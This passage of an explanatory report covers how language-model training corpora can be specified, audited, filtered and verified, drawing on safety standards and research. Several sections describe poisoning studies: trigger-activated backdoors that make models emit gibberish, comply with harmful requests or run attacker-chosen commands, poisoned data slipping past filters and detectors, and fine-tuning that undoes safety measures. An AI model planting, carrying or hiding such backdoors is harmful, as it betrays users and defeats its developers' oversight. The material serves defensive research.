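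A developer could also prepare for deletions by dividing the corpus into, say, 20 parts, training a separate model on each and combining the models' answers. Deleting one page would then require retraining only one model, but 20 random deletions would require retraining about 13. Each model would also learn from only 5% of the data, and the resulting loss of ability is probably too great for a general-purpose model.

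Most research on unlearning tries to avoid retraining from scratch, usually by giving a finished model a short period of additional training so that it stops producing the unwanted material. The results are hard to verify because the ideal comparison is a model that never saw the material, and training that model is what the developer wants to avoid. Researchers have also repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten material, sometimes after a little further training and sometimes just by storing the weights with less precision. This suggests that the methods often suppress knowledge without removing it.

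What counts as successful unlearning also depends on the request. The publisher may be satisfied if the model no longer reproduces its articles word for word. Developers can reduce this copying during training, as both Apertus versions do by excluding some tokens from the prediction targets. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this largely prevented verbatim recall of test passages, even after the first model had trained on them 128 times. The woman probably wants the model to retain no information about her illness, which is harder to achieve if other pages mention it. For the drug doses, the wrong numbers have to be removed and the model also has to give the right ones.

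Developers will therefore probably apply most changes only to the next model. That can be a reasonable policy if, for each released model, they record its corpus baseline and every document removed or corrected since. They should then be able to tell which models learned from the wrong drug doses, including any that started from an older model's weights.

The annex to TR 5469 recommends planning for foreseeable changes during development, for example with a "model change protocol" that specifies what to do in each case. For a language model, such a protocol could let a single opt-out request wait until the next corpus. Wrong drug doses in the corpus might require immediately filtering the model's answers and retesting its medical advice, then withdrawing the model if it fails the test. A team that sets these rules before training can decide without the pressure of having already spent millions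 of dollars on a finished model.

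## What a training corpus could be verified against

A developer with a perfect manifest knows which corpus it has, but not whether it is the right one. Verification needs a requirement to compare the corpus with, and there may not be one. Clause 9.2.1 of TR 5469 is headed "Non-existence of an a priori specification". According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, choosing the training data in machine learning replaces writing a formal specification, and what the specification would have stated is only implicit in the data. This makes verifying the data circular. If recordings of 200 motors are the specification, they match it by definition, even if a common type of motor is missing.

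Safety engineers avoid this circle by starting from the harm the system could do. They derive a safety requirement from a hazard, use that requirement to describe the conditions in which the system has to work, and derive the data requirements from those conditions.

### From a missed stop sign to a data requirement

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, sets out the most detailed public method for this. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), published by the British standards body BSI, gives a worked example for a detector that finds road signs in a self-driving car's camera images.

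One hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and drives into a junction. A safety analysis determines how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, and the engineers turn this into requirements for the detector. When a stop sign on the car's path is within 80 metres, the detector has to find it in 95% of frames and place it within 1.2 metres of its true position. False detections have to occur in fewer than 1% of frames (the wording of this requirement is slightly ambiguous, but this must be the intention).

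The 95% applies to frames rather than signs. At 30 mph and ten frames per second, a camera takes about 60 frames over the last 80 metres. If misses were independent, the detector would almost never miss a sign in all 60. But mud on a sign is there in every frame, so a detector could reach 95% overall and still miss one sign in 20 in every frame. So the engineers must also specify the conditions in which the detector must work.

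Hawkins does this in two further requirements. The detector must reach a mean average precision of 0.90, a score that reflects both finding the signs and drawing boxes in the right places. It must also do so across six features of the environment, each with three or four levels: rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Hawkins calls the list simplified. It leaves out snow, for example, unless a snow-covered sign counts as obscured.

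The data requirements cover four properties, which go back to *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019):

- Relevance: the data match the setting in which the system will operate.
- Completeness: the data cover that setting, including combinations of its features.
- Balance: the classes and features occur in suitable proportions within the dataset.
- Accuracy: the measurements and labels are correct.

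The use case has about 52,000 images with 43 classes of sign, and the checks went as follows:

| Property | Data requirement | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The images represent what the car's own camera will see | Another camera took them, but its resolution is identical and its performance comparable |
| Relevance | All signs are ones found on UK roads | The images came from Germany, so the team removed signs that don't apply in the UK |
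| Accuracy | Every box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trained its labellers and checked random samples |
| Balance | Every UK sign has the same number of images | Some wildlife warnings were rare, so the team merged them into one class; it also dropped surplus speed limit signs |
| Completeness | The images include every viable combination of the six features | Heavy rain was too rare, so the team added synthetic images |

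The results don't fully meet the requirements. Ashmore and colleagues give a dataset with only German signs as an example of irrelevant data for a system on UK roads, but removing German signs doesn't supply missing British ones. Merging the wildlife warnings mostly changes the requirement instead of meeting it. Neither problem necessarily matters much for stop signs, but a reviewer can see both and object because someone specified beforehand what the data should contain.

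AMLAS also calls for a separate report justifying the data requirements. The report has to show that data meeting them would make it possible to train a model that satisfies the safety requirements. The guidance states that data alone can't guarantee that training will produce such a model.

### Road and aviation standards in progress

The use case is based on ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, which requires developers to be able to trace each dataset requirement to a safety requirement. ISO published it in December 2024, marked it for revision in February 2026, and registered two parts of a new series in October. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will contain only general requirements, and later parts will cover the details about machine learning.

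Aviation uses a similar chain. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) explains that the guidance from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, starts with how people will use the system and the domain in which it will operate, then defines a design domain for the learned component. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for evidence that a system works "within its declared operational domain". It also asks for controls on how developers collect, select and label data, and on the data's quality and representativeness.

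These rules are not final either. EASA proposed detailed specifications in November 2025 and published a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the corresponding industry standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, in June 2026, but EUROCAE lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

All these texts assume somebody can describe where the system will operate. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of AMLAS, states that it mainly concerns traditional machine learning rather than large language models.

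### How many combinations are enough

Even for road signs, completeness in the full sense isn't achievable. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, or 74,304 if each of the 43 classes of sign needs all of them. The 52,000 images couldn't cover that many even if each showed a different combination. Excluding combinations that can't occur would help, but probably not enough, since the real images will mostly show ordinary weather. AMLAS counts 16,856 combinations in a similar example and concludes that completeness isn't possible for most practical systems. The developer should instead find the gaps and argue that they don't make the system unsafe.

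Annex C of TR 5469 offers a more economical standard, which it takes from a Japanese guideline on machine learning quality. The Bureau of Indian Standards text grades it by how demanding the application is:

- At the low level, the developer needs some data for every attribute linked to a major risk, and for combinations of factors that together create a serious risk.
- At the middle level, the data should also cover every pair of values for particularly relevant risk factors. For the road signs, there has to be an image with heavy rain and severe damage, one with heavy rain and strong fog, and so on.
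- At the high level, the developer sets a standard for each risk, such as all pairs or all triples, depending on how severe the risk is.

A dataset that has ten attributes with five values each has 5^10 = 9,765,625 possible full combinations. But ten attributes form only 45 pairs, and each pair has 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of values, so there are 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs of values to cover. The same counting gives the other figures below.

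| What the data must cover | Six road sign features | Ten attributes with five values |
|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 21 | 50 |
| Every pair of values | 183 | 1,125 |
| Every triple of values | 847 | 15,000 |
| Every full combination | 1,728 | 9,765,625 |

An item with ten attributes covers 45 pairs at once, so a few dozen well-chosen items can cover all 1,125. Pairwise coverage is also realistic for the road signs, where counting separately for each class gives 7,869 pairs. 52,000 images could easily cover them if the images varied enough.

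Pairwise coverage can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine, such as low sun, rain and a half-hidden sign. It also comes from software testing, where a program that handles a case correctly once will normally do so again. A network may need hundreds of images before it handles a case reliably, so one image per pair is a very low minimum for training data. Annex C allows a developer that can't get enough data for a case to loosen the coverage standard, but the developer should then test that case on the integrated system.

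A web corpus would easily meet requirements on document counts, but choosing which attributes to count is difficult. Suppose a developer sorted the 9.7 billion web documents of Dolma 3 by ten attributes with five values each, such as language group, subject, age and length. Each combination of ten values would contain about 1,000 documents on average, though the distribution would be very uneven. By this measure the corpus would look far more complete than the road sign images. But the scheme in Annex C starts from attributes linked to identified risks, and nobody has shown that the length or age of web pages affects whether a model gives safe advice about burns.

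### Is completeness undefined for a general-purpose model?

A simple argument concludes that nobody could make that choice for a frontier model:

1. Completeness is relative to a stated use.
2. A general-purpose model has no single stated use.
3. So the completeness of its corpus is undefined.

It is hard to define completeness usefully without specifying a use. Data covering every input a model can accept may be impossible to collect. Ashmore and colleagues mention models that take 256 by 256 greyscale images, and the number of possible images of that kind has about 158,000 digits. They therefore also consider completeness relative to the inputs a model may receive in its intended setting, and describe even this as an open challenge. A corpus can also be complete relative to a catalogue, for example if it contains every article in a Wikipedia snapshot. This is easy to check without a stated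 use, but it doesn't show that the articles are enough for any particular use, so the first premise still holds for safety purposes.

The second premise is true but weaker than it seems, because a model with no single use can still have many stated uses. Developers know that people will use it to write code, translate letters and ask about symptoms. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a team can also define a system's domain through a profile of real-world usage. A developer with an earlier model in service can build this profile from millions of conversations. If 3% of them concern medicines, the next corpus should presumably cover medicines well.

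Such a profile has limits as a source of safety requirements. It describes what people asked the old model, and they will use a more capable one in new ways. It also gives little weight to rare requests, which may be the most dangerous. Somebody trying to misuse the model will deliberately ask for something unusual. Engineers building a road sign detector also face rare cases, but they can at least list the kinds of weather it must handle.

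The conclusion is therefore too strong. The premises imply only that a corpus can't be complete in general. It can still be complete for a particular use, and there are at least three ways to state that use.

A developer could require the corpus to cover a domain, for example by giving the correct dose of each of 1,500 medicines for adults, children, pregnant women and people with kidney disease. A pharmacist could specify these 6,000 entries, and a search program could look for them. The requirement would be as concrete as those in the road sign example.

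A developer could verify a training corpus against requirements derived from a hazard, such as the model giving a parent the adult dose for a small child. That hazard leads to a requirement for children's doses, much as the missed stop sign leads to one for images in fog. But it's hard to say how many wrong doses per 1,000 answers would be tolerable. The car's engineers could work out an acceptable number of missed signs because they knew the road, the speed and the brakes. A model's developer can't do the same because they don't know whether the person asking is a parent, a paediatric nurse who will notice the mistake or a novelist.

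If a hospital deploys the model to draft discharge letters, most of that missing information becomes available. The hospital knows the patients, the medicines and who checks the letters, so it can work out what the data must satisfy. But it sets these requirements after the developer has frozen the corpus and trained the model. The hospital can apply them to its own test set and any data it uses to adapt the model, but it has to accept the original corpus as it is.

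Car manufacturers have a partial solution to this timing problem. Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a chip before knowing which car it will go into. The supplier assumes requirements, designs the chip to meet them and publishes the assumptions. The carmaker then checks whether those assumptions are true of its car. A model developer could similarly publish a list of assumed uses, with the data requirements for each and the results of checking them. The hospital could then check whether discharge letters, or something close to them, were on the list.

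This would improve on leaving completeness undefined, but it wouldn't cover unlisted uses. It would also work better for completeness than for balance. Most completeness requirements only set a minimum, so a developer can satisfy 500 of them by adding data. But the shares of a training mixture have to add up to 100%, so raising the share of medical text for one use lowers the share of program code for another. Somebody would have to decide which use matters more, and a hazard analysis of one use at a time can't determine that.

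### Requirements to exclude

Developers can also require that certain material is absent. In the road sign example, the team had to remove signs that don't apply on UK roads, a requirement that depended on where the car would drive. For a web corpus, several important exclusions hardly depend on how the model will be used. Images of child abuse are illegal whatever the model is for, and test answers in the training data make test results misleading.

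Exclusion requirements are also easier to apply, because a reviewer can usually judge each document on its own. A reviewer can check a single page for a payment card number, but has to consider the whole corpus to decide whether it covers enough medicine. The table shows exclusion wordings that a developer could use, with hypothetical numbers, and compares them with inclusion requirements.

| Aim | A requirement someone could check | What it doesn't cover |
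|---|---|---|
| Exclude illegal content | No file matches the hash lists of named child protection organisations | Illegal material that nobody has listed yet |
| Exclude test answers | No document shares 13 consecutive words with a question or answer from 40 named tests | Paraphrases, translations and tests written later |
| Exclude personal data | No payment card or national identity numbers | A blog post about a named neighbour's illness |
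| Exclude hazardous knowledge | No document that a written guideline classes as a production method for a listed toxin | Harmless-looking pages that add up to a method |
| Include many languages | At least a billion tokens in each of 50 named languages | Whether the text is any good |
| Include what a stated use needs | The adult and child doses of 1,500 named medicines | Every use that nobody stated |
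| Include everything a general-purpose model needs | None | |

Test answers are the easiest exclusion to specify, because the developer has the tests and can define a match mechanically. Illegal content is nearly as easy to specify if a trusted list of it exists. Without a list, the developer has to interpret the law, which differs between countries and is still unsettled for much copyrighted text.

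Some personal data, such as card numbers, has a fixed format, so a program can test whether a number is valid. A requirement of "no private information" is much harder to define for a corpus full of news reports, court judgments and obituaries, because the same sentence about a person's health may be public knowledge if she is a head of government and a serious intrusion if she isn't.

A requirement about hazardous knowledge is the hardest to state, and it again depends on how the model will be used. A model for vaccine researchers may need virology papers that a developer would prefer to keep out of a public chatbot. The requirement also needs a guideline for distinguishing a chemistry textbook from a production method, which two reviewers could apply with similar results. Low agreement between reviewers, measured by kappa on a sample of 500 pages, would show that the requirement isn't ready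 before anyone filters billions of pages.

None of these wordings sets a tolerable number of failures. "No card numbers" means zero, and no filter finds everything, so a developer also has to state an acceptable failure rate if it wants a requirement it can honestly pass. It has to show separately that removing the material changes what the model can do.

An empty corpus would pass every exclusion requirement, so developers also need requirements for what the corpus must contain. The two kinds can conflict. A page for emergency doctors about treating nerve agent poisoning may describe the agent, its effects and the lethal dose. Including the page helps meet a requirement for medical coverage but may violate one that excludes chemical weapons information. The developer should decide which requirement has priority before running the filter, because otherwise the outcome will depend on a threshold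 that may have been set without considering the conflict.

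## Checking a corpus too large to read

*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC 42119-2, 2025) adds data quality testing and model testing to the test levels that software teams already use. Teams typically test the data first, to reduce the risk that a poor dataset produces a poor model. They choose tests according to the risks they have identified, and a review of a dataset counts as a test, much as a code review does. Human reviewers can check 2,000 thermal images one by one, but not 20 billion documents.

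A developer can therefore have people read a tiny part of the corpus, or have programs go through all of it.

### Random samples

If a fraction p of the documents is defective, the probability that n random documents are all fine is (1 − p)^n, which is very close to e^(−pn) for small p. This probability drops to 5% when pn reaches about 3. So if a reviewer checks n random documents and finds no defect, the team can say with 95% confidence that the defect rate is below 3/n.

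The size of the corpus doesn't appear in this formula. A clean sample of 3,000 pages, about 50 hours of reading, puts the defect rate below 1 in 1,000 whether the corpus holds a million documents or 20 billion. But in the larger corpus, a rate just below 1 in 1,000 could still mean nearly 20 million bad documents.

The last column below shows how likely a sample is to contain at least one of 250 bad documents in a corpus of 20 billion. One document in 80 million is bad, so a sample needs about 240 million documents to have a 95% chance of containing one.

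| Random documents checked | Reading time at a minute each | Bad documents still possible after a clean sample | Chance of including one of 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 20 million | 0.004% |
| 300,000 | 3 working years | 200,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 million | 9 working years | 60,000 | 1.2% |
| 240 million | 2,200 working years | 250 | 95% |

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every defect. If they notice only half, the bound doubles to 6/n. Developers repeat some sources in training, so a sample from the list of documents can understate a defect concentrated in those sources. Sampling from the training data with the repeats included avoids this.

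### Audits of web text

The best-known early audit by sampling is *What's in the Box?* by Luccioni and Viviano (2021), who analysed 81 GB of text, about 1% of a Common Crawl snapshot. They found hate speech on 2% to 6% of pages and sexually explicit material on about 2%.

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a language model, GPT-4o, to review three million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl and two filtered corpora derived from it, C4 and FineWeb. They instructed the model to distinguish toxic pages, which promote harm, from pages that only discuss harm, such as advice on suicide prevention. It labelled 4.1% of the Common Crawl pages as toxic, compared with 2.1% for C4 and 3.9% for FineWeb. FineWeb had less than half as much toxic sexual content as Common Crawl, but nearly twice as much content promoting self-harm, including extreme dieting.

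The two audits roughly agree on sexual content in Common Crawl, but Mendu and colleagues found hate and violence on only 0.2% of pages, at most a tenth of the earlier figure. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The earlier audit relied partly on keywords, which also match a news report about a racist attack, whereas the later one counted such reports separately. A statement like "3% of the corpus is hateful" is therefore hard to interpret without the guideline used to classify the pages.

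With a million pages per corpus, the sampling error is only about 0.04 percentage points, so the reviewer's mistakes matter much more. On 491 pages that two experts had labelled, GPT-4o found 79% of the toxic ones (its recall), and 87% of the pages it called toxic were toxic (its precision). Recall was 87% for sexual content but only 57% for ideological harm, which includes health misinformation. Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model, found just 23% of the toxic pages with the same instructions, so a developer who swaps the model can't assume the old error rates still hold.

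Even GPT-4o's error rates don't carry over directly to the three million pages. At most 167 of the 491 labelled pages were toxic, so a precision of 87% means the model wrongly flagged roughly 5% of the non-toxic ones. At that rate, false alarms alone would have exceeded the 4.1% of Common Crawl pages it flagged. The false alarm rate on ordinary pages must be lower, presumably because the labelled set was mostly pages on sensitive subjects, but Mendu and colleagues don't report it.

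Most of those 491 pages came from about 50,000 candidates that the team had selected from a million using deliberately over-inclusive instructions. Those instructions had caught all of about 200 pages that the team had found through search engines. By the 3/n rule, they could still miss 1.5% of such pages, and possibly far more of any kind that the team hadn't thought to search for. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4o, so a repeat of the audit would probably have fewer errors, but somebody would still have to measure them against human labels.

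### Searching the whole corpus

A search index works like the index of a book, but lists every occurrence of every word. Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb*, built one for 1.5 TB of German, French, Italian and Swiss German web text that a Swiss project had prepared for training. The 634 GB of German took nearly eight hours to index. The smaller French text took about 15 hours because the team had divided its index into too few parts. Afterwards, every search took less than two seconds.

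Such a search covers every document, so its result needs no confidence interval. If the developer searches the exact text for a certain sentence and gets no hits, no document contains that sentence. Altemir Marinas and colleagues also keep a simplified version of the text without accents, word endings or common words, which is convenient for finding variants but can't prove that an exact phrase is absent. With either version, somebody has to know what to look for. An engineer who has found one drug dose that a conversion error multiplied by ten can search for others with the same pattern, but wouldn't know what to search for before finding the first.

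Counting can turn up things that nobody knew to look for. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) measured how much text each website contributed to C4 and found that Google's patent search contributed the most. Many of those patents had gone through machine translation or text recognition, so machines had produced part of the supposedly human-written corpus. *What's In My Big Data?* by Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) used counting and search to examine ten corpora totaling more than 35 TB, and found that about half the documents in RedPajama and LAION-2B-en were duplicates.

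Developers can state the result of removing exact copies with near certainty, which is true of few other operations on a corpus. Deduplication also helps reviewers, because they can judge a defective template once even if it appeared on a million pages. It doesn't measure the quality of the remaining copy, and it doesn't catch bad documents that differ from each other.

**Test questions.** A developer can check for contamination by splitting each test item into overlapping runs of, say, 13 words and looking up every run in the index. Dodge and colleagues used a stricter check, an exact match ignoring capitals and punctuation. For tests where a model has to write text, they found about 2% to 25% of the reference answers in C4, depending on the test. For a second group of tests, they searched only for the inputs and found about 2% to more than 50% of them. The highest figure came from a test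 whose passages were Wikipedia sentences, which a web corpus would be expected to contain, but the questions about those passages were rarely in C4. A contamination report should therefore count passages, questions and answers separately, because a model can get full marks from memory alone only if it has seen the answers.

A looser match would also find some paraphrases, but it flags innocent text too, such as a page that states the same well-known fact.

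**Known illegal images.** LAION withdrew LAION-5B because of a Stanford report, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). Thiel had to search the dataset for images that researchers may not lawfully possess or view. Thiel used LAION's own safety scores to select likely entries and sent their web addresses to PhotoDNA, which matches images, even resized ones, against fingerprints of known abuse material. Thiel then looked for close neighbours of the matches and used a classifier to find images that were on no list. The search found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations had confirmed about a thousand of them.

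That is roughly one entry in 1.8 million. A random sample of a million entries would have had a 42% chance of containing at least one. The true number was probably higher than 3,226, because Thiel examined only entries with a high safety score and many of the images were no longer online. The search proved that the defect was present, but it couldn't prove that a cleaned dataset is free of it.

### Filters

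Suppose a million of the 20 billion documents are unwanted. A classifier with 99% recall would find 990,000 of them and leave 10,000 in the corpus. If it also flagged 1% of the harmless documents, the developer would lose 200 million of them, about 200 for every unwanted document removed. A stricter threshold would leave fewer unwanted documents in the corpus but remove more harmless ones.

Losing 1% of a corpus is serious if the lost documents have something in common. Otherwise it matters little, since developers already throw away most of the crawl. C4's developers removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6% in White-aligned English. In a sample of the removed pages, only about 31% belonged to groups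 of largely sexual content.

Real filters also fall short of 99% recall. Mendu and colleagues trained a model small enough to run on a whole corpus. It found 81% of toxic pages with 88% precision, measured against GPT-4o's labels, which also contain mistakes. If 4% of 20 billion pages were toxic, a filter with 81% recall would miss about 150 million of them.

A developer could instead have a better language model read the whole corpus. At 1,000 tokens per document, 20 billion documents come to 20 trillion tokens. If reading a million tokens costs 10 cents, reading them all costs $2 million, which a company that spends far more on training can afford. But the model makes mistakes, and some defects aren't visible in the documents at all.

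The 3/n rule also applies to recall. The team can hide 300 known bad documents in the corpus before filtering. If the filter finds all 300, its recall for documents like those is above 99% with 95% confidence. Showing 99.9% takes 3,000 hidden documents. The test doesn't measure recall for kinds of documents the team didn't hide. Running a second filter after the first helps less than it seems to if both miss the same kinds.

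In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the text an attacker adds to other people's web pages survives ordinary curation. They simulated the attack on stored pages from a Common Crawl snapshot, without altering any live website, and processed the pages with tools that the Dolma 3 developers had used. Extraction kept the planted text in 72% of cases. Rule-based filters then kept 29% of the pages, the language filter kept 40% of those, and the quality filter kept 47% of the remainder. This left 5.5% after all three filters, and deduplication made no difference.

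The filters removed nearly 95% of the attack, but they also removed about 93% of similar pages to which nobody had added anything. They rejected most of the pages for reasons that had little to do with the planted text, so the 95% figure is almost no evidence that they can recognise poison.

### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training text, usually assumed that an attacker controls a percentage of the corpus. Even 0.1% of 20 billion documents is 20 million, which few attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of documents matters more than the percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

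The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. It spread 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the training text. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and twice as much, to separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of clean text. It ran each combination three times, producing 72 models in total.

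The planted behaviour was a backdoor that was supposed to make the model produce gibberish only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. The researchers chose gibberish partly because they could measure it directly after pretraining. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared how unpredictable the resulting text was.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough to compromise any model, while 250 worked at every model size. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. That model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest one, but the extra text didn't protect it.

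The researchers found the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they gave a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switches its language from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned a finished model to comply with harmful requests if a trigger was present. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

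The main result is fairly narrow. Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than inserting a security flaw into a program. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens, while Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion, about 140 times as many. The team didn't test whether the backdoors survive realistic post-training, and in the language experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened them. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours.

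In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) addressed two of these gaps. They poisoned only the pretraining data of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean post-training data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker. With the more effective of two triggers, the agent did so at least once in 32 attempts for 13% of the test prompts with the smallest model, 52% with the middle one and 93% with the largest.

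Those results took about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training tokens. In a smaller comparison with the less effective trigger and one run per setting, reducing the number to 2,500 lowered the success rate from 20% to 1.4%. So the backdoor didn't disappear, but ten times as many documents as in the 2025 study achieved very little. The experiment shows that a harmful backdoor can survive post-training. It doesn't show that 250 documents are enough for one. (Hu and colleagues credit the 2025 study with showing survival through post-training, but Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess it.)

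Graf and colleagues got a different result for model size. They planted a preference for one company over its competitor, and after instruction tuning their larger models retained less of it. A model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. What survives post-training apparently depends on the behaviour, so neither trend can safely be used to make predictions about frontier models.

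For somebody checking a corpus, the exact threshold matters less than its order of magnitude. If the threshold were 25,000 documents instead of 250, a sample of a million documents from 20 billion would have a 71% chance of containing at least one of them, and the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

### Which defects a developer can bound

Some kinds of damage do depend on the share of bad text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training data and measured how much worse the resulting models predicted clean text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the corrupted share, although the exponent varied with model size and the stage of training. Sampling works well for this kind of defect. If a reviewer finds no garbled page among 300,000, the garbled share is below 1 in 100,000, and the effect on general quality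 is probably negligible.

The same applies to other common defects that a reviewer can recognise, such as pages in the wrong language or explicit sexual content. The developer can estimate how common they are, filter them, and sample again to bound how many remain. If the developer can specify the text exactly, a search gives a count instead of a bound.

Rare accidental defects are harder to find, but they often share a cause. A faulty converter damages thousands of pages in the same way, so finding one damaged page may lead to the rest. An attacker who plants defects will try to avoid such a pattern.

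Deliberate defects are hard to find more because they can look like ordinary data than because they are rare. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) hid 100 planted examples among 5,040 clean mathematics exercises, so nearly one in 50 was bad. A person could read the whole set in a couple of weeks. Three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge checked it, and in most configurations they found none of the planted examples, which looked like ordinary exercises. Reading more documents doesn't help a reviewer detect examples like these, and the 3/n rule gives no bound on how common they are.

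Comparing documents with each other is more promising than judging them one at a time. An attack works only if its documents push the model in the same direction, and this can leave a pattern. *TraceGuard* (2026) searches for these patterns in collections of images and captions. It suppressed many of the attacks in 19 test configurations, but it also removed harmless data from clean collections, and attackers who know the method may be able to evade it.

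Anthropic points out one advantage for defenders, who can inspect the data and the trained model after the attacker has chosen the documents. That requires the developer to have kept the exact corpus as a frozen baseline. If somebody discovers a backdoor two years later, an engineer can search that baseline for the trigger and find where it came from.

The hardest defects to find are those that no single document contains. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) notes that language-model judges can work well when a behaviour is obvious from the documents, but that the task becomes much harder when the signal is subtle and spread across a dataset. The paper reports a method that identifies a planted trait in a controlled test using both a poisoned and a clean dataset, but a developer with a web corpus has no clean version to compare it with.

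*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where even the complete set of bad documents looks harmless. The researchers told a model to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Another copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists for other users, generated by a model without the German instruction. After fine-tuning on the mixture, the model answered 72% of ordinary questions in German if the name Michael appeared in them, and none if it didn't.

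The researchers' explanation is that the first 5,000 lists don't show whether the trait belongs to the name or to the task of continuing numbers. The clean lists have the same task without the name, so they let training attach the trait to the name. The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. When the researchers mixed examples of cheating on tests with clean answers, the rate of misaligned responses rose from 7% to 16% under the instructions that had accompanied the cheating, but did not rise under ordinary instructions.

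These were fine-tuning experiments on fairly small models, and the poisoned examples made up about 5% of the largest mixture of number lists, far more than an attacker could expect in a web corpus. Adding unrelated data also weakened the effect, and nobody has shown it in pretraining. But the effect undermines the safeguard of testing a doubtful source separately before adding it to the corpus. A developer could have read all 5,000 lists, trained a test model on them, found nothing wrong with either, and approved them.

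## Whether a checked corpus tells us how the model will behave

Engineers check the source code of the motor program because they care about what the running program does. The check is useful because compilation preserves meaning. The definition of the programming language fixes what the line about 130 degrees does, and IEC 61508 asks for evidence that the compiler is reliable, since a faulty one would break the link between source and program. A similar argument for training data has three steps:

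1. A model's behaviour derives from its data.
2. So properties of the data constrain its behaviour.
3. So a corpus that passes verification is evidence that the model is safe.

The first step is roughly true, setting aside the model's design, the training settings and any tools the model gets later. The second doesn't follow, because training takes the place of the compiler, and no specification defines how a given document will affect the model.

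How well a checked corpus predicts a model's behaviour seems to depend on the kind of behaviour. If no document mentions the result of a particular virology experiment, the model can only guess it. But it can piece together many skills from ordinary material, and tendencies such as rudeness or a readiness to help criminals barely depend on particular facts.

### Removing hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the case most favourable to the argument. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with documents about hazardous biology and some without. To find those documents, they had a language model extract technical terms from about 24,000 texts on the subject. The strong filter removed every document containing at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase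 of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the documents flagged in the final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The team measured hazardous knowledge with a multiple-choice test on harmless topics close to bioweapons research. A model could score 46% on the original test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25% by guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scores each answer separately, without showing the model the alternatives. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance. These models showed no decline in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

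The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, using 305 million tokens of relevant text over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as well as models that had learned the material and then received a protective treatment. The best of those treatments, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training even on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid this protection, but it taught the filtered models none of the missing biology.

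Each attack took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, so computing costs would hardly deter anyone. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be harder to get, because the benchmark and its texts cost over $200,000 to make.

The filtered models could still use information they were given, and they answered well when the researchers put a paper's abstract before each question. A model with a search tool can find such abstracts itself, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that this limits what any measure taken during training can guarantee. Circuit breaking helped here, but fine-tuning combined with supplied text defeated every defence the team tried. Checking the corpus therefore covers at most what the model knows by itself, while the hazard comes from the model together with its tools.

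The models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped scaling up once the unfiltered version passed 50% on the standard biology test, and gave none of the models any chat training. A multiple-choice score also doesn't directly measure whether somebody could build a weapon.

### How complete the removal has to be

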